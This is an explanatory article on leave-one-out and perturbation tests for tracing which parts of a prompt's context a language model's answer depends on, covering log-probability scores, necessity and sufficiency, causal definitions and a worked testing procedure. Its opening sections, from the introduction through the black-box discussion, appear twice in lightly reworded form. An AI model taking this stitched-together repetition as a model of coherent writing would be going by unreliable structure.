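# Leave-one-out and perturbation-based explanations of language models: finding the context a model needs for its answer

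## What removing context can show about a model's answer

Leave-one-out and perturbation-based explanations show which pieces of text a language model's answer depends on. People now give language models a lot of material along with a question, such as search results, contracts, medical notes and worked examples. To learn which of it mattered, a tester removes part of it, reruns the model on the rest and compares the two answers. Leave-one-out removes one piece at a time. Perturbation is the broader term, which also covers removing several pieces together or replacing them with something else. Neither requires access to the model's internals, so both also work on commercial systems that outsiders can use only by sending text and reading the reply.

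Take a small invented case. A customer asks a model how long the warranty on a water pump lasts, and pastes in three sentences from the leaflet:

- "The pump comes with a steel mounting bracket."
- "Customers must report a fault to the dealer within 30 days of noticing it."
- "The length of the warranty is in the sales contract."

Suppose a customer asks a model how long a warranty lasts, and the model wrongly answers 30 days, which is the deadline for reporting a fault. When the customer deletes the sentence about faults from the context and asks again, the model replies that it cannot find the length of the warranty. This change shows that the deleted sentence led to the wrong answer.

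### Prompts, responses and probabilities

The prompt is all the text the model receives. It contains the question, usually some instructions, and the context, which is the material the tester can remove. The response is the text the model writes back. The tester divides the context into parts and keeps or removes each part whole. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, mostly use sentences as parts, though a part can be as large as a document or as small as a word. The size of the parts affects what the tester can learn, because deleting a whole leaflet would show only that the answer came from somewhere in it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, point out that retrieved documents and worked examples already have obvious boundaries, but somebody has to decide where to divide other text.

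A language model writes its response one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the prompt and the response so far, and the system picks from among them. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps. With *R* for the response, made up of tokens *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, *C* for the context and *Q* for the question:

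$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_i p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the whole response has a probability of 0.684. This product shrinks quickly as responses get longer, so a response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of less than one in a billion. Researchers therefore use the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The log-probability is about −0.38 for the short response and −21 for the long one. A log-probability of zero would mean that the model was certain to write exactly those words, and the number falls further below zero as the words become less likely. It doesn't measure whether the response is true, so the pump answer could have had a very high probability.

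### What a user of a black-box model can observe

A model is a black box when the tester can see only its inputs and outputs. The tester can send as many altered prompts as time and money allow, but can't see the model's internal computations or, often, the text that a reasoning model generates before its reply. Only some providers return log-probabilities.

Google added token scores to the Gemini interface on its cloud platform, Vertex AI, in July 2025. Dong (2025) explains in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that a developer can see the score of each chosen token and of its top alternatives. Dong presents this as opening up the model's reasoning. That seems to me too strong a claim for any list of scores, because a score shows how likely a token was but not what in the prompt made it likely.

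## What removing context can show about a model's answer

Leave-one-out and perturbation-based explanations are methods for finding out which pieces of text a language model's answer depends on. People now give models a lot of material along with a question, such as search results, contracts, medical notes and worked examples. To learn which of it mattered, a tester removes part of the material, runs the model again on the rest and compares the two answers. Leave-one-out removes one piece at a time. Perturbation is the broader term and also covers removing several pieces together or replacing them with something else. Neither requires access to the model's internals, so the methods also work on commercial systems that outsiders can use only by sending text and reading the reply.

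Take a small invented case. A customer asks a model how long the warranty on a water pump lasts, and pastes in three sentences from the leaflet:

- "The pump comes with a steel mounting bracket."
- "Customers must report a fault to the dealer within 30 days of noticing it."
- "The length of the warranty is in the sales contract."

A customer asks a model how long a warranty lasts. The model answers 30 days, mistaking the deadline for reporting a fault for the length of the warranty. When the customer deletes the sentence about faults and asks again, the model replies that it cannot find the length of the warranty, so the wrong answer depended on the deleted sentence.

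### Prompts, responses and probabilities

The prompt is all the text the model receives. It contains the question, usually some instructions, and the context, which is the material the tester can remove. The response is the text the model writes back. The tester divides the context into parts and keeps or removes each part whole. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses sentences as parts, though a part can be as large as a document or as small as a word. The size of the parts limits what the tester can learn, because deleting a whole document would show only that the answer came from somewhere in it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives retrieved documents and worked examples as material with obvious boundaries, and points out that somebody has to decide where to divide other text.

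A language model writes its response one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the prompt and the response so far, and the system picks from among them. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps. With *R* for the response, made up of tokens *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, *C* for the context and *Q* for the question:

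$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_i p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the probability of the whole response is their product, 0.684. Such products shrink fast, and a response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of less than one in a billion. Researchers therefore use the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The sum is about −0.38 for the short response and −21 for the long one. A log-probability of zero would mean that the model was certain to write exactly those words, and less likely responses have more negative log-probabilities. These numbers don't measure whether a response is true, and the wrong answer about the pump could have had a very high probability.

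### What a user of a black-box model can observe

A black-box model is one that the tester can observe only through its inputs and outputs. The tester can send as many altered prompts as time and money allow, but cannot see the model's internal computations or, often, the text that a reasoning model generates before its reply. Some providers also return log-probabilities, but support is inconsistent.

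Google added log-probabilities to the Gemini interface on its cloud platform, Vertex AI, in July 2025. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) explains that a developer can see the score of each chosen token and of its top alternatives. These scores show how likely each token was but not what in the prompt made it likely, so Dong overstates their value by presenting them as opening up the model's reasoning. A later post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return no log-probabilities, while the older 2.5 Flash does.

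OpenAI's users have run similar checks in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. In one survey, GPT-5.1 returned scores with up to five alternatives per token. GPT-5.2 returned the chosen token's score, but requests for two or more alternatives failed with a server error. GPT-5.4 worked for one participant at a setting where it had failed for another, so the details may well have changed. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability fields among those ignored when developers call Claude through OpenAI's software library. The page doesn't cover other ways of calling Claude.

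Even where scores are available, they may be for the wrong response. A removal test needs the probability of the *original* response under the shortened prompt, but the features that Dong and the forum users describe return scores for whatever the model has just written, which may be a different response after a removal. If the answer is a single token, such as "yes", it may still appear among the alternatives. For a longer answer, the tester needs a way to make the model score a text that it did not just produce. Otherwise the tester has to work from the replies themselves and check whether the new answer is still correct, or still the same. The outcome measure is whatever quantity the tester compares before and after the removal.

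### The inference from a changed answer

If a tester removes part of the context, changes nothing else, and the model's answer changes, then the answer depended on that part in this prompt.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces the reasoning behind removal-based explanations to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. If two situations are alike in every respect but one and their outcomes differ, the circumstance that differs is the cause or part of it. Psychologists call this a subtractive counterfactual. People use it on events they cannot replay, such as when they ask whether a fatal car crash would have happened if the driver had taken another route home. A tester can rerun a language model without part of its context and compare the answers, which makes the inference much more reliable.

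When the probability of a fixed response is available, the comparison becomes a subtraction. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the leave-one-out score of part *sᵢ* as

$$\log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

where the second term is the log-probability of the same response once *sᵢ* has gone from the context. Suppose the answer "30 days" has a probability of 0.6 with the full leaflet and 0.03 without the sentence about faults. The score is then about 3.0, a twentyfold fall. If deleting the sentence about the bracket takes the probability from 0.6 to 0.58, the score is 0.03. A score like this can register an effect too small to alter the wording of the reply.

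This conclusion applies only to this prompt. With a different question, or with the sales contract pasted in beside the leaflet, the sentence about faults might have had no effect. The conclusion is also only about the model, not the world outside it. As Covert and colleagues stress, a model's diagnosis may depend on an entry in a patient's record that has nothing to do with the cause of the illness.

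Removing part of the context without changing anything else is harder than it looks. A model that picks its tokens at random can give two different answers to the same prompt, and deleting a sentence can leave a later "it" with nothing to refer to.

A changed answer is better evidence that the model depended on the removed part than an unchanged answer is that it didn't. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reasonably expect that removing a part that led to a response will substantially affect that response, but this can fail when the context repeats the same information. If the leaflet had given the 30-day deadline twice, the model could have made the same mistake from either copy, and deleting one would not have changed the answer.

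### Causing an answer and supporting it

The sentence about faults caused the answer about the warranty but does not support it, because a deadline for reporting faults implies nothing about how long a warranty lasts. Researchers have used "attribution" for both causing an answer and supporting it, and Worledge and colleagues proposed separate names for the two. Contributive attribution identifies text that caused the model to respond as it did, while corroborative attribution identifies text that supports what the response claims, as a citation should.

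If a model misreads a sentence in a leaflet and gives a customer the wrong figure, the answer depends on that sentence even though the sentence doesn't support it. Someone looking for support would find none in the leaflet and might conclude that the model had invented the figure. A removal test leads to the sentence that the model misread, which the customer can then check.

A source can also corroborate an answer that the model would have given without it. Worledge and colleagues use the question "What is the diameter of the moon?", with the answer 3,475 kilometres. An encyclopaedia entry that gives this figure would corroborate the answer. But a model may well have learned the figure in training, in which case it would give the same answer with the entry deleted.

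Whether a text counts as support depends on the standard. Worledge and colleagues list three common ones:

- exact match, where the words of the answer appear in the source;
- valid paraphrase, where the answer restates something in the source;
- textual entailment, where the answer follows logically from the source.

In the pump example, the words "30 days" appear in the sentence about faults, so an exact-match check on those words would accept the sentence as support, while an entailment check would reject it.

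By any of these standards, support is a relation between two texts, so the same sources would support the same answer from another model. Contribution depends on the particular model, so reading the documents cannot establish it. Worledge and colleagues first define contribution for training data, by comparing the model with one trained without the source in question. In an appendix they suggest the version relevant here, which compares the model's answer with what it would have produced if the source had not been in the prompt. This comparison requires running the model again but not retraining it.

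### Three choices in any removal test

There are many ways to explain a model's behaviour by removing parts of its input. Covert and colleagues examined 26 such methods and showed that, although most look different, three choices define each of them: how the method removes parts of the input, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the effects. The choices are independent, and by mixing them the researchers built and compared more than 60 new methods.

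Covert and colleagues consider removing inputs from models that take a fixed set of them, such as a patient's age and test results. Such a model usually cannot run with an input missing, so something has to replace it. Some methods insert a default value, others average over many plausible values, and a few train a separate model without the input. Language models accept prompts of varying length, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete parts of the context outright, though they note that they could have used a placeholder instead.

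How a removed input is replaced can change which inputs look important. Averaging over values that fit the remaining data has attractive mathematical properties, but Covert and colleagues warn that it can make an input look important when the model does not use it. Suppose a lending model uses only income. Postcode can still receive a high score, because knowing the postcode narrows the range of plausible incomes. That score might be useful to someone studying patterns in the data, but it would mislead someone asking what the model used.

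A test of removing context can measure changes in the answer's text, in the probability of the original response, or in correctness against a known right answer. These measures can disagree. In an example from Worledge and colleagues about the moon's diameter, removing a source might change "3,475 kilometers" to "3,475,000 meters". The original wording may have become much less likely, even though the claim is the same. If the new answer is "At least 3,000 kilometers", the original claim no longer follows from it, and a test that compares meanings would count the source as a contributor. In the pump case, deleting the sentence about faults improves the answer, so a tester who measured only lost accuracy would overlook the one sentence that mattered.

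Twenty sentences have just over a million possible subsets, too many for a reader to go through, so the results have to be summarised. The simplest way is to remove each part alone and report one score for each. Another is to report each part's Shapley value, which is its average effect over all the orders in which the parts could be added. A method can also skip scores and report a small set of influential parts. Covert and colleagues see a trade-off between completeness and ease of understanding, and cite a user study in which people had more trouble with detailed charts of Shapley-type scores than with simpler explanations.

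### From erased words to context attribution

Two papers from 2016 set out much of how to apply removal to text, both for models that are now of historical interest.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which treats any classifier as a black box. For text, LIME deletes random selections of words from a document, records the classifier's output for each version, and fits a weighted sum to the results, with versions closer to the original counting for more. The weights in the sum are the explanation. In the paper's best-known example, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which was not apparent from its accuracy. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism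 class.

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased input words, units inside the network, and single components of word vectors, and measured how the log-likelihood of the correct label changed. In film-review sentences, some words had negative scores, meaning that erasing them made the correct label more likely. One was "skip" in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", which is enthusiastic even though "skip" usually signals a bad review. Li and colleagues also searched for the fewest words whose removal would flip the model's decision.

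One of their findings points to a difficulty that also arises with repeated evidence. In one widely used set of word representations, a single component dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the network, another component took its place. When they removed both and retrained, performance did not drop, so the network had depended heavily on a component that it could do without after retraining.

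These classifiers chose from a fixed list of labels, so the probability of a label was an obvious thing to measure. A language model, by contrast, can respond with any text. Liu and colleagues credit Cohen-Wang and colleagues with coining the term "context attribution" in 2024 for tracing such a response back to parts of the context, and treat it as a special case of the older work on input features. *ContextCite* measures the probability of the response that the model actually gave. For a long response, the tester can choose a single statement and measure its probability given the context, the question and everything the model wrote before it.

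Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and Liu and colleagues ran theirs on Llama and Qwen models of about 70 billion parameters. Anyone can download these models, so the researchers could compute the probability of any response under any prompt. Someone testing a closed commercial model can copy the design of these experiments, but often has to judge from the replies alone whether the answer has changed.

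## What makes evidence necessary or sufficient

When the context contains the same evidence twice, the model needs one of the copies, but either one will do. A single importance score cannot express that. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) distinguish two meanings of "important". A part of the input is necessary if changing it would change the answer, and sufficient if keeping it would preserve the answer whatever else changed.

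### Definitions

Let *U* be the full set of parts in the context, *S* any subset of *U*, and *U* ∖ *S* the parts not in *S*. The tester gives the model *S* along with the question and the instructions, then checks whether the answer meets some standard, such as being correct or matching the original answer. The value *v*(*S*) is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The definitions assume that the model meets the standard with the full context, so *v*(*U*) = 1.

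| Term | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary part *s* | *v*(*U* ∖ {*s*}) = 0 | The model fails without *s*, even with everything else in place. |
| Sufficient set *S* | *v*(*S*) = 1 | The model passes with *S* and no other part. |
| Minimal sufficient set *S* | *v*(*S*) = 1, and *v*(*T*) = 0 for every *T* ⊊ *S* | *S* is sufficient, but stops being so if it loses any of its parts. |
| Counterfactual set *S* | *v*(*U* ∖ *S*) = 0 | The model fails when the tester removes all of *S* and keeps the rest. |
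| Minimal counterfactual set *S* | *v*(*U* ∖ *S*) = 0, and *v*(*U* ∖ *T*) = 1 for every *T* ⊊ *S* | Removing *S* makes the model fail, but removing only some of *S* does not. |

The symbol ⊊ means "is contained in, but smaller than". A minimal set stops qualifying if any of its parts are removed, but it need not be the smallest qualifying set, and one prompt can have several minimal sets of different sizes. A necessary part is a counterfactual set with one member. If the model passes with no context, perhaps because it learned the answer in training, the empty set is sufficient.

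### The footbridge

Take a question about when a footbridge reopened, with four sentences as context:

- A: "The footbridge closed in 2011."
- B: "The footbridge reopened three years after it closed."
- C: "The reopening was in 2014."
- D: "The footbridge is green."

Suppose the model answers "2014" whenever it has C, or both A and B, and otherwise replies that it cannot tell. There are 16 ways to select from the four sentences, but D never changes the answer, so the table needs only eight rows.

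| Kept, with or without D | Removed from A, B and C | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | A, B, C | cannot tell |
| A | B, C | cannot tell |
| B | A, C | cannot tell |
| C | A, B | 2014 |
| A, B | C | 2014 |
| A, C | B | 2014 |
| B, C | A | 2014 |
| A, B, C | none | 2014 |

No single sentence is necessary, because the model still answers "2014" when any one of them is removed. But the model cannot answer without any context, so someone who removed one sentence at a time and looked only at the answers would see no effect and could wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the context.

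The minimal sufficient sets are {C} and {A, B}. The minimal counterfactual sets are {A, C} and {B, C}, because removing either set leaves the model with only half of the calculation.

These results depend on what the tester holds fixed. If the question had been "The footbridge closed in 2011. When did it reopen?", B alone would have been sufficient. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) faced the same issue in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, where they asked language models to match invented clients with financial advisers. To test whether one fact about a client was sufficient, they masked the other 17 facts but left the descriptions of all 13 advisers in the prompt. Without those descriptions, no fact about a client could determine the choice of adviser, so they describe their scores as relative to this fixed material.

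The results also depend on what counts as passing. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) defines necessity and sufficiency by whether the model answers correctly, while *ContextCite* measures the probability of the model's original response. Checking for a correct answer and checking for the same answer give identical tables for the footbridge but different ones for the pump. The sentence about faults is sufficient for the model's answer of 30 days, but nothing in the leaflet is sufficient for a correct answer, so under a standard of correctness there is no success to explain. An answer can also change and stay correct. If the question were "Name a year in which the footbridge was closed throughout", removing part of the context might change the reply from 2012 to 2013.

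### How each family of sets determines the other

To stop the model from answering "2014", the tester has to remove at least one member of every sufficient set. For {C} that means removing C, and for {A, B} it means removing A or B. The smallest removals that do both are {A, C} and {B, C}, which are the minimal counterfactual sets. Conversely, to preserve the answer, the tester has to keep at least one member of each minimal counterfactual set. Keeping C is enough, and so is keeping both A and B.

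A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one member with every set in the family. Using Raymond Reiter's 1987 theorem on diagnosing faults in systems, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal counterfactual sets, and vice versa. A part is therefore necessary only if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set. The footbridge has no necessary part because {C} and {A, B} have no member in common.

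*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) notes that the relation is useful for finding explanations. It is also useful for checking that none is missing. Ignatiev and colleagues use a decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a book. It predicts "skip" for anything long, and "read" for anything short if the thread is new or the author is known. For a short item in a new thread by a known author, they give {short, new thread} as the only minimal sufficient set, but {short, known author} is another. We can tell that their list is incomplete because, if it were complete, changing the thread alone would flip the prediction, and the tree still predicts "read" because the author is known.

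All this assumes that adding text never turns a pass into a fail, and language models give no such guarantee. Consider a different context for the footbridge question, made up of C and two new sentences:

- E: "A newspaper reported that the footbridge reopened in 2016."
- F: "The newspaper later withdrew its report."

Suppose the model answers "2014" when given C alone, "2016" when given C and E, and "2014" when given C, E and F. F is then necessary, because removing it from the full context produces the wrong year. But F is not in the only minimal sufficient set, {C}, so the hitting-set relation fails.

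This also happens in practice. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, tested a film review classifier on the words "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched", which it rated negative. The word "even" was enough for a negative rating when placeholders replaced all the other words. Replacing only "choose" with a placeholder made the rating positive, although "even" was still there.

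Ignatiev and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a sufficient set to guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. The equivalent for a removal test would be to require that the answer stay the same whenever *S* is present, whichever other parts are removed. By this standard, C is not sufficient, because adding E changes the answer, but {C, F} is, and the relation holds again. Checking every combination would take about a million runs with 20 parts outside *S*.

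### Causes that are not necessary

Many people would say that C helped to cause the answer "2014", even though the answer would have been the same without it. Philosophers and lawyers use the term "overdetermination" for cases like this, in which an effect has more causes than it needs.

The usual legal test for a cause is whether the effect would have happened without it, known as the but-for test. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, show that this test fails when two arsonists drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest and either match alone would have burned the whole forest down. Neither match passes the test, so the fire seems to have no cause. Halpern and Pearl instead apply the test under a contingency, a change to some other part of the situation. If the second arsonist had not dropped a match, the fire would have depended on the first match, and vice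 versa, so each match is a cause.

The same reasoning applies to the footbridge example. Removing A makes the answer depend on C, so C is a cause. Removing C makes the answer depend on both A and B, so they are causes too. D is not a cause, because the answer never depends on it, whichever other sentences are removed.

The contingencies need limits, or almost anything could count as a cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a prisoner who dies if one man loads a gun and another fires it, or if a third man shoots him. This rule has the same form as the footbridge's. Suppose the first man loads the gun, the second never fires, and the third kills the prisoner. The original 2001 definition made loading the gun a cause, because the loading would have mattered if the second man had fired and the third had not. That definition would also make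 A a cause of an answer based on C, even in a prompt that never contained B. The 2005 definition blocks this result.

Halpern's later definition is stricter because the tester may hold other things at their actual values but not change them. When either fire-starter was enough, neither counts as a cause by itself. The two together are the cause, and each is part of it. For the footbridge, with only the sentences and the answer in the analysis, the causes are {A, C} and {B, C}, which are exactly the minimal counterfactual sets. Halpern acknowledges that calling each fire-starter a cause by itself may be closer to intuition, but his definition distinguishes a fire that needed both fire-starters from one that needed only one. I find his version more useful for removal tests because it identifies which removals change the answer and leaves the reader to decide what to call the members of each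 set.

Halpern has also proposed a measure of responsibility, which *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies to a forest fire started by both lightning and an arsonist. Each has a responsibility of 1/2 if either alone would have started the fire, and 1 if both were needed. A, B and C would each get 1/2, although C can produce the answer alone and A cannot.

Sometimes one sufficient cause takes effect before another can. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. We can still identify her throw as the cause because her rock hit the bottle and his did not. A tester cannot observe a comparable intermediate event in a black-box model. The table of answers would be the same whether the model used only C, only A and B, or all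 three.

### Probabilities and frequencies

A model that gives different answers to the same prompt calls for probabilities. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define them for an event *x*, such as the presence of a sentence, and an outcome *y*, such as a correct answer. A prime means that the event or outcome is absent, and a subscript marks a hypothetical change, so $y_x$ means that the outcome would be *y* if *x* were made true. The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are

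$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y) \qquad\qquad PS = P(y_x \mid x', y')$$

*PN* is the probability that the answer would have been wrong without the sentence, given that the sentence was present and the answer was right. *PS* is the probability that the answer would have been right with the sentence, given that the sentence was absent and the answer was wrong.

Both compare what happened in a run with what would have happened in the same run under another prompt, and nobody can observe both. Suppose that a model is right in 90 of 100 runs with a sentence and in 60 of 100 without it. Two quite different situations fit these results:

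| Number of runs in which the model would be | If the sentence never hurts | If the sentence sometimes hurts |
|---|---|---|
| right with or without the sentence | 60 | 50 |
| right only with it | 30 | 40 |
| right only without it | 0 | 10 |
| wrong either way | 10 | 0 |

If the sentence never hurts, *PN* is 30/90, or 0.33, and *PS* is 30/40, or 0.75. In the other situation *PN* is 40/90, or 0.44, and *PS* is 1. Tian and Pearl derived the tightest possible bounds for such cases, and here these are the bounds. They require that nothing else influences both the cause and the effect, which holds when the tester decides at random which runs include the sentence. The lower bound for *PN* is

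$$PN \ge 1 - \frac{P(y \mid x')}{P(y \mid x)}$$

Courts have used a version of this bound. When people exposed to a substance are more than twice as likely to fall ill, the bound exceeds one half, so the exposure was more likely than not necessary for an exposed person's illness. The bound is exact if the cause never prevents the effect. This assumption is often reasonable for a toxic substance but less so for a sentence in a prompt, as the withdrawn newspaper report shows.

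Experiments on language models usually report simpler scores. To score necessity, Pawar and colleagues changed one factor, ran the model three times and counted how often the answer differed from the original. To score sufficiency, they kept that factor, removed or masked the others they could change, and counted how often the answer stayed the same. They also call these scores *PN* and *PS*, but they can differ from Tian and Pearl's quantities. In the example with 90 and 60 correct runs, if the original answer is the right one, the necessity frequency is 0.4 because 40 of the 100 runs without the sentence go wrong. If the sentence never turns a right answer into a wrong one, ten of those 40 would have gone wrong even with the sentence.

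The two versions of sufficiency start from different prompts. When A is the only sentence kept, the model never answers "2014", so A's frequency is 0. Tian and Pearl's *PS* involves adding A to a prompt that lacks it. This corrects the answer if the prompt already contains B, but not if the prompt is empty.

Trinh and colleagues measure sufficiency and necessity over many questions, relative to the accuracy the model gains from having the full context. Sufficiency is the share of that gain the model keeps with only the top-ranked passages, and necessity is the share it loses without them. With Llama 3 8B and a method called TokenShapley, the top two passages recovered 59% of the gain, but removing them lost only 19%. The researchers attribute such a gap between sufficiency and necessity to other passages supplying the same information.

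### Applying the two notions to models

Watson and colleagues treat a set of parts as a rule for predicting the model's answer. Sufficiency is the rule's precision, the fraction of inputs containing the set that produce the answer. Necessity is its recall, the fraction of inputs producing the answer that contain the set. Both depend on which inputs the tester includes. If every selection of footbridge sentences is equally likely, C has a precision of 1 and a recall of 4/5, because one of the five rows with the right answer lacks C. {A, B} also has a precision of 1, but its recall is 2/5.

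Tian and Pearl's *PN* for C over the same selections is 3/4, because the answer becomes wrong in three of the four rows with C when C is removed. For the full prompt alone, *PN* is 0. The necessity of C can therefore be 0, 3/4 or 4/5, depending on the definition and the range of prompts, so a figure for necessity means little unless both are given.

Watson and colleagues built a procedure called LENS on these measures. It works through the candidate sets from the simplest up, keeps those whose precision reaches a chosen threshold, and skips any that contain a set it has already kept. It then reports the combined recall of the sets it kept, which for {C} and {A, B} would be 1. They compared LENS with Anchors, an earlier method that returns a single set of sufficient conditions, on 100 inputs from a dataset of German credit records. Anchors fell short of the 0.9 threshold on 14% of the inputs,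 and LENS on none. The test favoured LENS because it checks every combination. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that checking every combination is often impractical, and they had to reduce emails to about ten fields, such as sender and subject, to apply LENS to spam.

Balkır and colleagues gave each word separate scores for necessity and sufficiency. In "I hate women", a good hate speech detector should treat "women" as necessary but not sufficient, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech and merely mentioning women is harmless. They masked random selections of words and filled the gaps with a language model trained on inoffensive text. They scored a word's necessity by how often the classification changed when they replaced that word, and its sufficiency by how often the classification stayed the same when they replaced other words. For efficiency, they dropped some of the conditions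 in the formal definitions, which makes the scores closer to simple frequencies than to Tian and Pearl's probabilities.

The scores matched the classifiers' mistakes on other sentences well. For one classifier trained on tweets, "women" and "Muslims" had similar necessity scores in hateful sentences (0.82 and 0.89) but very different sufficiency scores (0.29 and 0.81). When Balkır and colleagues tested it on neutral or friendly sentences, it flagged 2% of those that mentioned women and 78% of those that mentioned Muslims. A single importance score could miss such differences. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, gave "Muslims" almost the same importance in two other classifiers (0.39 and 0.37), but the word's sufficiency scores were 0.82 and 0.41, and the classifiers wrongly flagged 78% and 22% of the harmless sentences about Muslims. The evidence comes from only six classifiers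 and from sentences built on templates, but the gaps are large.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reports that many common explanation methods do not reliably identify necessary features or sufficient ones. Pawar and colleagues found that the two criteria also rank factors differently in recent language models. They asked eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families to name the three factors that most influenced each decision, then ranked those factors by necessity and by sufficiency. Across models, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 for choosing an adviser and from 0.38 to 0.87 for rating the risk of prompts.

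## Running a leave-one-out test

To run a leave-one-out test, the tester follows these steps:

1. Fix the question and the instructions, and send them word for word in every run.
2. Divide the context into parts.
3. Run the model on the full context and record the outcome measure.
4. Delete one part, leave the others in their original order, and run the model again.
5. Subtract the new value from the full-context value. The difference is the part's score.
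6. Put the part back and do the same with the next one.
7. Repeat the runs if the model's answers vary.

If the tester didn't restore each part before deleting the next, the third score would come from a context also missing the two parts deleted earlier, and the scores would depend on the order of deletion.

With *m* for the outcome measure, *C* for the context and *sᵢ* for one part of it, the score is

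$$\text{score}(s_i) = m(C) - m(C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

Liu and colleagues use the log-probability of the original response as *m*. The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so their score depends on how many times less likely the response becomes.

Suppose a member asks a library's chatbot how long she can keep a DVD. The context contains three rules, and the model answers "seven days":

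- "Members may borrow a DVD for seven days."
- "Members may borrow a book for three weeks."
- "The library closes on public holidays."

| Rule removed | Probability of "seven days" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | |
| DVDs | 0.20 | ln(0.90 / 0.20) = ln(4.5) ≈ 1.50 |
| books | 0.95 | ln(0.90 / 0.95) ≈ −0.05 |
| holidays | 0.90 | 0 |

A positive score means that the part made the response more likely. Without the DVD rule, "seven days" is four and a half times less likely, though the model may still produce it because a week is a common lending period. The book rule has a negative score because it made "seven days" less likely, probably because it contains "three weeks" as an alternative. When the model is confident, negative scores are always small, even for a seriously distracting part. Removing a part can raise a probability of 0.90 to at most 1, which gives a score of −0.11.

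A score of zero means that deleting the part made no difference while the other parts were present. The model may not have used it, or another part may contain the same information.

Testers should report the probabilities along with the scores. A fall from 0.009 to 0.002 also gives a score of 1.50, although the model was unlikely to give that response either way.

### Choosing the parts

Splitting the context into larger parts takes fewer runs, but it can hide effects that cancel out. If one sentence in a document makes the answer more likely and another makes it less likely, deleting the whole document may give a score close to zero.

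Removing one sentence at a time locates the evidence more precisely, but a sentence often depends on its neighbours for its meaning. If several sentences each contribute a little, their individual scores may also be too small to notice. Paragraphs are a reasonable compromise, since a pronoun and the noun it refers to are usually in the same paragraph. Liu and colleagues used sentences for questions about Wikipedia articles and paragraphs for questions about research papers.

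The tester can use parts of different sizes. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced MExGen, a procedure that scores large parts first and then divides only those whose scores pass a threshold and are among the highest few. The other parts stay in the prompt undivided. By repeating this, the tester can go from paragraphs to sentences, phrases and single words without scoring every word in the context. The tester can also exempt some text from deletion, such as punctuation and prompt templates.

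In IBM's worked example *MExGen for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, a small model called Granite receives five passages about Alaska and a question about the coldest state of the contiguous USA. It answers "Alaska", which is not in the contiguous USA. At first the fifth passage has the lowest score, 0.34. IBM then divides two of the other passages into sentences and repeats the procedure. The fifth passage now has the highest score, 0.81, although its text has not changed.

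IBM's example uses C-LIME, a variant of LIME that deletes parts in various combinations and fits a weight to each part. A passage's score can therefore depend on how the tester divided the rest of the text. Plain leave-one-out avoids this problem because deleting a passage leaves the same text however the rest is divided.

### Choosing an outcome measure

| Outcome measure | What the tester needs | What it can miss |
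|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the original response | a model that can score a given text | whether the new answer means the same |
| Same answer or not | a rule for when two answers match | effects too small to change the answer |
| Correct or not | the right answer | a change from one wrong answer to another |
| Text similarity | a way to compare two texts | a small change in wording that reverses the meaning |

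Someone investigating a wrong answer should usually check whether the answer stays the same when part of the context is removed. Checking whether the answer is correct is suited to finding out which documents a system needs to perform well.

Text similarity is useful for long responses, such as summaries, that rarely come out the same twice. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the term "scalarizer" for a function that turns a response into a number. They tried five that need only the text of the two responses:

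- Sim represents each response as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction.
- BERTScore does something similar word by word, taking each word's surroundings into account.
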